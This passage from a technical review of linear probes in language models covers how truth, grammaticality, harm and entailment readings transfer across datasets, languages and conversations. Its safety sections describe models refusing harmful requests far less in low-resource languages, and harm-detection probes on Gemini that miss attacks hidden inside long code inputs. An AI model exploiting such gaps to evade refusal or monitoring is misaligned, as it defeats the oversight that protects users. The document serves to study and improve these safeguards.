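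They also tested how much the different kinds of truth have in common. First they trained a probe on all the kinds of data together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction alone classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing these shared directions, they trained a separate probe on each dataset. Each probe still worked well on its own dataset but performed close to chance on the others. In another experiment, they erased all linear information about one kind of truth. New probes for the other kinds were still perfect on their own data, but each now transferred to some kinds and failed on others.

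Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions at every level of generality. This may be true of the probes more than of the models, since a probe can use any feature that happens to correlate with the label in one dataset.

Assistant training seems to reduce how much the model's representation of truth is shared across types of statements. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

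The difficulty of a statement also limits transfer. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed but made the task harder, using statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five cities. With two cities, the model can compare the facts directly without counting, which may be why the direction learned from the easier task worked poorly on the harder one.

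A probe trained on single sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred well to statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96 at layer 25. Adding an instruction to judge correctness raised the average to 1.0. However, the instruction also made the probe directions for city statements almost perpendicular to those found without it, and made transfer drop sharply at some layers. A truth probe trained on bare statements may therefore need rechecking when the same statements appear inside a question.

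### Grammaticality across phenomena

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found broad transfer for another concept, grammaticality. It is a demanding test because sentences can be wrong in very different ways. "These dogs likes to jump" has the wrong verb form, while other errors involve pronouns or word order. Li and Kim trained difference-of-averages probes on one set of sentences for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, then tested the probes on 40 sets covering various grammatical phenomena.

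When the probes read the last token, the share of successful combinations ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. Excluding tests within the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points on average. Some of the signal was still specific to a phenomenon, since accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena. This gap was 14 points at the word where the error first becomes apparent. The representation may become more general as the model reads on, but the gap could also be smaller at the last token because it is a more uniform place to compare sentences.

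Ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable too, so the probes might have been detecting unlikely text. To check, Li and Kim trained probes on the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Testing on sentences with implausible meanings lowered accuracy by only about one point on average. Probes for grammaticality succeeded on other properties, such as plausibility and factual truth, 11% of the time, compared with 56% for other grammatical phenomena.

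A probe counted as a success in these tests if it beat one trained on shuffled labels by at least five percentage points, so a successful probe could be little more than 55% accurate. Even in the five models with the strongest results, average accuracy in English was about 67%. The probe was deliberately simple and always read the final layer, which probably lowered the scores. Grammaticality thus has a direction that carries over widely between phenomena, but a probe using it would still misjudge about one sentence in three.

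## The same concept in different languages

Translation changes almost every token in a text but should preserve its meaning, so it tests invariance more severely than rewording does. Most recent studies concern harmfulness, because models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer the same request in a language with little training data. The model may not represent the translated request as harmful, or it may do so and still not refuse. Probes can help distinguish these explanations, although the studies so far cover only open models with about 30 billion parameters or fewer.

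### Refusals and harm readings in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tests both explanations on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It groups 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Each high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive, and each low-resource language, such as Swahili, Amharic or Khmer, makes up less than 0.1%.

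On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70% and Qwen refused 29%. GPT-4o mini judged which replies were refusals. It agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample and mostly erred by counting answers as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

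The researchers then computed a difference-of-averages harm direction from the ten high-resource languages together. Scores along this direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including several in which the model rarely refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores, so they were less likely to reach the range where the model refuses. This resembles Case 3 in the worked example, where the ranking still holds but the threshold no longer fits. One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

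Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that the models represent harm as well in Khmer as in English. The study took its harmful requests from collections of dangerous instructions and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks, so the two groups differ in topic and style as well as in harm.

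### Harmless look-alikes

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, ran the comparison in English and nine other languages with two sets of prompts. The easy set again contrasts dangerous instructions with Alpaca tasks. The hard set comes from XSTest, a collection in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process and one about how to kill a person. Token count alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on the easy set, but only 0.53 on the hard one.

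For each set, they trained a probe on the English prompts alone and tested it on machine translations. The table gives the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B and for Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed to be multilingual. The last column shows translation quality.

| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard | Back-translation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | – |
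| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 | 61.9 |
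| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 | 55.5 |

On the easy set, the Qwen probe worked almost perfectly in every language. Its score fell by less than 0.04 on the hard set in French, Spanish and Mandarin, but by between 0.20 and 0.42 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. In Amharic, it did little better than guessing on the hard set.

Easy negatives can hide a loss of this size because the probe can also use topic and style to tell them from harmful examples. Suppose the gap $r$ between harmful and harmless scores, which determines the AUC in the earlier bell-curve formula, has two parts. In English, harm contributes 4 and differences in topic and style contribute 3. In Swahili, the part due to harm shrinks by nearly three quarters, to 1.1, while the part due to topic and style stays at 3. On easy negatives, $r$ then falls from 7 to 4.1, but the AUC falls only from 1.000 to 0.998. On hard negatives,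 which differ from the harmful examples only in harm, $r$ falls from 4 to 1.1 and the AUC from 0.998 to 0.78.

Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages. However, they tested how well their probe transfers to other languages, without refitting it in any of them. Harm might be just as readable in Telugu along a different direction.

The choice of layer may also have enlarged the drop. Balani and Panda read each set at the layer that worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 of 28 for the easy set and layer 23 for the hard one. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) report in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* that late layers can be much more language-specific than middle ones. In Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, a probe could tell six languages apart almost perfectly near the start and end of the network,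 but identified the right one only 40% of the time at layer 11 of 19. Scoring both sets at both layers would show how much of the drop comes from the negatives.

Their paper also describes the 200 harmful prompts in the hard set as safe, which would leave nothing harmful to detect. This is probably a mistake, since XSTest consists of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

### Translation error as a rival explanation

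Machine translation tends to be worse for languages with less data, so bad translations could produce the same pattern as a weak representation. To check, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and scored their overlap with the originals in character sequences, from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet the Qwen probe lost 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across the nine languages, lower scores went with larger losses (a correlation of −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

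This is reasonable evidence that translation quality is not the whole explanation, but the score is a crude measure for look-alikes, which often depend on a single word. If a translator renders "kill" in the question about a computer process with a verb used only for living things, the translated question becomes nonsense or sounds violent, yet it may still translate back perfectly. Such errors would hurt results on the hard set much more than on the easy one, but would barely change a score averaged over characters.

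Harmful text may also be harder to translate. Aziz and colleagues used a model that scores similarity of meaning to compare their back-translations with the originals. Harmful requests scored high, from 88 to 96 out of 100, but lower than harmless requests in all 22 languages. Translation models with safety training may also refuse to translate a harmful-looking request or change its meaning, according to *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026). A softened request would correctly get a lower harm score.

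*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) suggests that translation errors matter more for extreme cases than for averages. Translation quality correlated only weakly (about 0.11 to 0.21) with how safely models responded overall, but badly translated prompts were over-represented among those with the largest safety gaps between English and another language. The average gap was 0.58 on the study's scale for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. Even a perfect translation can change the concept. The native speakers who examined some of the extreme cases had a category for prompts that kept their meaning but lost their harmful intent in the target culture.

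Another rival explanation is how the model splits text into tokens. Qwen needs 1.07 tokens per English word for the Mandarin prompts and 8.19 for the Telugu ones, and a request cut into many fragments may be harder to process. Balani and Panda found that languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more AUC. After they accounted for both tokenization and translation quality, the link between a language's resources and its loss was no longer significant. Hindi doesn't fit this explanation well, since it needs about as many tokens per word as Amharic but lost only 0.069 AUC. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resources, tokenization and translation quality, which tend to vary together.

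### How detecting harm and refusing come apart

In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra ran the refit test that Balani and Panda's study lacks. They paired 385 harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure and length. For example, they paired a request for a letter inciting violence with a request for a letter encouraging peace. They translated the pairs into 17 languages, sorted the languages (including English) into four tiers by resources, and trained a new probe in each language.

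In the upper three tiers, the refitted probes had an AUC of at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Swahili is in the third tier, yet Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B refused only about 5% of the harmful Swahili requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the probes approached chance in the late layers, so the models seem to have lost the harm signal itself in those languages.

Balani and Panda tested the same two models, so some of the poor transfer to Swahili may come from a change of direction. But replacing "violence" with "peace" removes the alarming word along with the harm, so a refitted probe could succeed by detecting such words. That would not be enough on XSTest, which also puts them in harmless requests.

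Ifebi and colleagues explain the gap between detection and refusal with a threshold, where a model refuses only when its activation reaches far enough along a refusal direction. Suppose the threshold is 4, and in English harmful requests reach 6 and harmless ones reach 1. If in Swahili they reach 3 and −1, a probe can still separate the two classes perfectly, but the model refuses neither. The lower scores that Aziz and colleagues measured fit this account.

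Kompella and Mahajan compared harm directions in Sarvam-30B across English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, using 100 harmful requests, each matched with a similar harmless one. At layer 11, the directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The average difference between harmful and harmless activations was larger in English, where its length was 37, than in the other languages, where it was 22 to 25.

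They also computed a refusal direction, as the average activation when the model refused minus the average when it answered. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. The separation along the harm direction peaked in the middle of the network, while the change that accompanied refusal grew steadily through the last layer.

One direction can affect another at right angles to it, because the layers between them can convert one signal into the other. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal at a middle layer throughout the reply, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse only about 13% of the harmful requests. The model therefore seems able to use the harm signal, but the signal often fails to produce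 a refusal on its own.

The languages may diverge in the later steps. In nearly every layer, Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 small sub-networks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely linked to harm. At layer 11, the English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language's list, but in the last layer it shared two at most. They offer this as a possible explanation for uneven refusals but did not test it directly. Their account of how refusal develops during a reply also rests on this one model, which reasons at length before answering.

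A model that doesn't refuse a request may have failed to understand it. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could recover the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Harmful output fell from 64.3% of responses in English to 52.7% in those languages, but refusals stayed near 25% and failed attempts rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. A study would therefore mistake confused replies for compliance if it counted only refusals, or for safe behavior if it counted only harmful content.

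### Comparing directions at a single layer

The close alignment in Sarvam-30B does not extend to every model and language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared harm directions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with the English one. Native speakers corrected the translations, which makes translation error a less likely explanation for their results. For English and another language $\ell$, with directions $r_{en}$ and $r_\ell$, they calculated how much of the English direction remained:

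$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}} = \cos(r_{en}, r_\ell)\,\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{en}\rVert}.$$

The percentage retained is low if the directions differ or if the other language separates the classes less widely. Swahili in Llama retained 27%, with a cosine of 0.46. Together these imply that its harm direction was about 59% as long as the English one. The other eleven combinations of language and model retained between −7.4% and 8.6%.

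Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages. Their conclusion seems hard to reconcile with that of Aziz and colleagues, who found harm readable in Swahili and Amharic. Unlike Oppong and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which should average out features peculiar to English. The plain cosine also poorly predicts how well a probe transfers. In Mistral, one of the models Oppong and colleagues tested, the English probe often rated harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe even though the cosine between the directions was negative.

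Native speakers also rewrote the harmful prompts to suit local culture. Within each language, the direction for these versions had a cosine of 0.95 to 0.996 with the direction for the literal translations. Both directions were computed by subtracting the same average for safe prompts, which guarantees some of the similarity, so the high cosines alone are not strong evidence that the direction is invariant to wording.

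The main figures from Oppong and colleagues also come from layer 16 alone, and a single layer can be misleading. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, compared English with Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and with Tajik. In Qwen2.5 14B, the Bashkir and English directions at layer 30 had a cosine of about −0.01, which would suggest that they are unrelated. But when she compared the directions at every layer, Bashkir aligned best with English at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik did so at about layers 20 to 25.

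A model may therefore build a similar representation at different depths in different languages, and a tester who picks the layer using only English data could conclude that a representation is missing when it just appears in a later layer. Searching for the best layer in each language can inflate the measured alignment, unless the tester chooses the layer on one set of prompts and measures the alignment on another. Translation is also a concern. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

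Some of the disagreement about angles may also come from noise in the probes. Ifebi and colleagues report angles of 40 to 65 degrees between English and other high-resource languages, while the cosine of 0.90 in Sarvam-30B corresponds to about 26 degrees. They fitted logistic regression to 770 prompts with several thousand numbers per activation, which leaves the direction poorly determined. The angle between two English probes trained on different prompts would show how much noise alone contributes. In the lowest tier, they found angles of 85 to 90 degrees. But probes that barely work have nearly random directions, and random directions in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

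### Entailment in four languages

The gap between what a probe can read and what a model answers also appears outside safety. *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (Ramos Fernandez, 2026) tested whether models can tell if one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, using the same sentence pairs in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. Olmo 3 7B was trained almost entirely on English, while Tiny Aya, with 3.35 billion parameters, was trained on all four languages. The table compares the F1 scores of the models' answers with those of final-layer probes trained and tested in the same language.

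| Language | Olmo, answers | Olmo, probe | Tiny Aya, answers | Tiny Aya, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Dutch | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Japanese | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Olmo's Japanese answers scored below 0.26, the score for always choosing the most common label, yet the probe did as well in Japanese as in Dutch. The comparison favours the probe because it learned the three labels from thousands of examples, while the model had to follow an instruction and produce the right word.

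The probe may also have succeeded by using word overlap or negation instead of entailment. In the Japanese data, the two sentences share about 60% of their words when one entails the other and 55% when they contradict, but only 27% when they are neutral. Negation often signals a contradiction. Ramos Fernandez trained a control probe on arbitrary labels determined only by the first noun in each pair. In Japanese, it scored only 0.14 lower than the real probe, so much of the real probe's high score may reflect how easily a probe can learn from these activations.

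Probes trained separately in different languages developed similar weights, especially in the middle layers. The cosine similarity of their weights reached 0.7 to 0.8 among English, Spanish and Dutch, and about 0.6 between Japanese and the others. Because the sentence pairs are translations of one another, the similarity could come from shared subject matter rather than entailment. The same objection applies to the harm directions in Sarvam-30B, which come from translations of the same 100 pairs. For Olmo, the control results partly address this objection, because the control probes also used parallel sentences and identical labels across languages, yet the cosine similarity of their weights was below 0.2.

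In Olmo's middle layers, probes trained on Japanese worked fairly well on the other languages, but probes trained on the other languages did poorly on Japanese. Ramos Fernandez suggests that the English, Spanish and Dutch probes rely partly on script and vocabulary that those languages share and Japanese lacks. Labelling differences may also contribute, since annotators relabelled the Japanese pairs and 13.4% of the new labels differ from the English ones.

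Two further training passes in the new language were enough to improve transfer substantially, although the probes' weights hardly changed (their cosine with the originals was at least 0.998). This fits a shift in scores, as in Case 3, better than a new direction. Testing whether the probes detect entailment or word overlap would require a harder dataset, with neutral pairs that share most of their words and contradictions without negation.

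## The same concept at different points in a conversation or a long input

A paraphrase or translation can accidentally change a statement's meaning. Testers can avoid this by keeping the statement's wording the same and varying only the surrounding text. However, the correct probe reading is then harder to determine, because earlier text can be a good reason to judge the same statement differently.

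### A factuality probe in a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of a factuality probe from turn to turn, mainly in the largest version of Google's open model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters). A language model wrote yes/no questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the researchers filtered the results by hand. Since "yes" and "no" were correct equally often, a probe that only detected the word "Yes" would do no better than chance.

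Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others were about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences). The researchers added each question to the conversation twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token, so they could see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained the probe on 90% of the generic questions and held out the rest.

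Their main measure is the margin score. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the correct and incorrect answers, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

A question whose correct answer scores 2 and whose incorrect answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 3. If it lowers only the correct answer's score, from 2 to −3, the question adds −2. A shift that affects both answers equally therefore doesn't change the margin, as in Case 3 of the worked example. A negative margin means that incorrect answers score higher overall. The margin doesn't show how many questions reversed, because a few questions with extreme scores can outweigh many others.

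### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first trained the probe on questions with no preceding conversation. They then added a short exchange before the held-out questions. In it, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model goes along with this, stating, for example, that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After the announcement alone, the probe separated correct and incorrect answers much less well. After the model's two sample answers, it ranked incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results recurred, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

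The probe may have measured which answer the model should give in context rather than which answer is true, because assistant training encourages true answers and the two are therefore the same in ordinary prompts. To separate them, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with opposite-day versions of the generic questions included, labelled by the real facts. A truth probe's training set can be balanced with negated statements in much the same way.

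*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also found that a truth probe can fail while the truth remains linearly readable. In its main case, a probe trained across mixed contexts recovered the true label with an AUC of 1.000 in the final layer. This required labelled examples in which truth and the rival property differ. Opposite day creates one such difference, but a long conversation may introduce others.

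### Replayed conversations

The researchers then applied the retrained probe to two conversations that Gemma had not produced, inserting the transcripts as though they were its own. One, from earlier published research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. Results were similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages as closely as they could. The reversal appeared across the later layers, starting around layers 24 to 26, where factuality first became reliably readable.

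Gemma's answers changed too. The table gives their accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%.

| Questions | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

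A tester could therefore have noticed the change by asking the questions again at the end. The chakra conversation also reduced accuracy on a different topic, the model's identity, by more than a quarter. The chakra conversation is the clearer of the two cases because the answer key for the consciousness questions assumes that the model has no experiences, which nobody can verify.

The reversal does not show that Gemma no longer represented the facts, because Lampinen and colleagues did not look for a new direction within the conversations. As with negation, refitting the probe on the topic questions alone would not settle this. The test needs a single probe that classifies both generic and topic questions correctly, before and after the conversation.

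They also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. They kept the 70 of 100 runs whose probes correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions when no conversation came first. After a conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on generic questions, so they were less robust than the probes trained with labels.

### Role-play or a change of belief

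The reading can change back quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the reading swung with whichever side was speaking. In another test, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an added exchange in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The addition moved the margin for chakra questions much of the way back, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also lowered the margin for generic questions, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

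Fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings barely changed. They changed more when the story was about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. The quick switches between speakers support this, although the study covers only a few conversations. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Size itself could explain this, or the smallest model may be worse at using the conversation.

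If playing a role is enough to reverse a truth reading, telling a model to be a historical figure should reverse it too. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras. For each person, they compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light.

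A detailed prompt made the model answer every identity question in character. For all 15 personas, the truth probe scored falsehoods the character believed only slightly higher than other falsehoods. Replacing the prompt with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life raised these scores less. Neither method made the probe score the character's false beliefs as true.

Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues probed a statement in the user's message, which the character need not endorse. This probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when the statements were in the model's own turn. Lampinen and colleagues' conversations also built up a role over several turns, and they concerned the model itself or spirituality rather than settled science. Applying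 both probes to the same conversations would show how much of the difference in results is due to the probes.

The chat format alone can also make a probe fail. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements. When they applied it to statements in chat format, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56 of Llama (AUC 0.92), but it did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30. A tester who had probed only those layers might have blamed the role for a failure that the formatting caused.

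### Steering at different points

Researchers sometimes change a model's behaviour by adding a concept direction to its activations while it computes its answer, which is called steering. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction they had trained to predict, from the activations at the token before the answer, whether the correct answer was "Yes".

With no conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes", as intended. After the chakra conversation, it made the model more likely to answer "No" to the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. A direction that works as intended in one long conversation may therefore not have the same effect in another. The experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction from the main study affects answers, because that direction comes from a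 different token.

### Relevant and irrelevant evidence

The chakra conversation contained no good evidence for its claims. Other contexts do contain evidence, and a good truth reading should take it into account. *Truth-value judgment in language models* tests whether probes distinguish contexts with evidence from those without it, using Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo 7B. These models are old and fairly small, but the design distinguishes several kinds of error.

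Each test has a premise and a hypothesis. For instance, the text describes a picture as showing four children playing in water, and the hypothesis is that the children are wet. A second dataset uses school science questions. If $p(h)$ is the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone and $p(h; q)$ is its probability after premise $q$, the premise effect is

$$\text{PE} = p(h; q) - p(h).$$

It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. The researchers then replaced the premise with random characters, or with an unrelated premise $q'$, neither of which should change the probability. They measured the error as

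$$\frac{|p(h; q') - p(h)|}{|\text{PE}|},$$

which is 0 if the irrelevant text has no effect and 1 if it has as large an effect as the real premise. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the science questions, using logistic regression probes from the most accurate layer. The last two columns are averages that leave out extreme values.

| Source of the probability | Hypothesis alone | After supporting premise | After contradicting premise | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
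|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Model's own answers | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Both probes moved in the right direction after relevant premises, including the one trained without premises. But random characters moved that probe about as much as real evidence did. Training with premises roughly halved the error. The model's own answers were as sensitive to irrelevant text as the probe trained without premises, so the probe is probably not the only cause. However, the error score counts movement in either direction, so it may partly reflect scatter around an unchanged average.

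When a text denies a premise, for example by saying that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect, the correct response depends on whether the model takes the text at face value or relies on its own knowledge. In the first case, it should lower its probability for anything the premise supports, and in the second it should ignore the denial. The study scores departures from both patterns, and a probe can satisfy both only by ignoring premises altogether. In its later layers, the instruction-tuned OLMo followed what the text asserted more than the base version did.

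The researchers also edited activations in the larger Llama 2, moving those of the tokens that call a premise correct towards "false" along the truth direction. The probability of hypotheses that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of those it contradicted rose. If the change had merely carried over from one sentence to the next, both probabilities should have moved the same way. The result is good evidence that the model uses the truth direction when it draws inferences, although the modest effect suggests that other parts of the activations contribute too.

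### Which context changes should matter

Before running an invariance test, the tester has to decide whether the concept being tested is "true", "true according to this text" or "what the current speaker would say". These usually coincide for a bare statement but can differ in a conversation.

| Change to the context | True in the world | True according to the text | What the speaker would say |
|---|---|---|---|
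| Unrelated text, or a different position | Same | Same | Same |
| Reliable new evidence | Same, but the model's estimate should move | May change | May change |
| An instruction to answer falsely | Same | Same | Reverses |
| A role with different beliefs | Same | Usually the same | May change |
| A story in which the claim is true | Same | Becomes true | Depends on whether the speaker is in the story |

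By this standard, the chakra reading is wrong if the probe measures truth in the world, since a conversation cannot give a language model spiritual powers, but correct if it measures what the speaker would say. The probe's swings during the two-sided argument also fit the second interpretation, even though Lampinen and colleagues had trained it to resist opposite day. Statements about "you", "today" or "the picture" need special care because the context can change the facts they refer to.

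For some concepts, a probe's reading should change during a conversation. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model (Ministral 3 14B, Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B) argue about subjective choices for ten rounds. They trained a probe to detect whether each copy agreed with the other's last message. The test is whether the probe's reading changes when the copy's stated opinion does.

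In individual conversations, the probe's reading rose and fell far more often than the models changed position. It switched between rising and falling at 54% to 71% of turns, depending on the model and topic. Random numbers would do so two thirds of the time, because the second of any three in a row is equally likely to be the highest, the lowest or in between. The switches may therefore be mostly noise, and many may be too small to change the probe's label. When the researchers averaged the readings at each turn across many conversations, the noise largely cancelled and the average followed the rise in agreement for most combinations of model and topic.

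The averaged reading also lagged behind behaviour, since the models stated a new opinion before the reading had fully changed. Simhi and colleagues attribute the lag to the model's internal representation, but the probe's training data may also have caused it. They trained the probe only on turns before anyone had changed opinion, so its examples of agreement probably came from models that had agreed from the start. A model that has just given in still has a long disagreement in its context.

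### Probes trained on short inputs

A probe that detects harmful requests should work equally well on short and long inputs, because a request for help with a cyberattack is just as harmful when the user pastes it in front of a large body of code. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained most of their probes only on short inputs, then placed harmful requests before, after or among code repositories. The same method produced ordinary inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

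A linear probe that averages its score over all $n$ tokens,

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j,$$

missed 99.13% of the long attacks. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and every other token scores −1. With 50 other tokens the average is 1.5, but with 899,950 it is almost exactly −1. The harmful tokens score the same in both cases, but the average no longer reveals them.

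An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look important. In its simplest form, with trained vectors $u$ and $v$, it computes

$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{u\cdot h_j}\,(v\cdot h_j)}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot h_j}}.$$

Giving harmful tokens more weight delays the problem but doesn't solve it. Even if each harmful token in the example had 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens would have only about 14% of the total weight in the long input, and the score would be about −0.3. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks.

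Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its token scores. Their MultiMax design takes the highest score instead of an average, so extra harmless text cannot lower it. However, a harmless input of a million tokens has many chances to produce one high score. The rolling design takes weighted averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest, so a single high-scoring token has less influence. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically searches for better programs, to find further designs.

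| Probe | Long inputs in training | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | No | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | No | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | No | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | No | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | No | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention | Yes | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

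The weighted error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is why the attention probe trained on short inputs has an error of only 3.53% even though it misses most long attacks. The best AlphaEvolve design had an error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the probe trained on long inputs. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit into the accelerators' memory.

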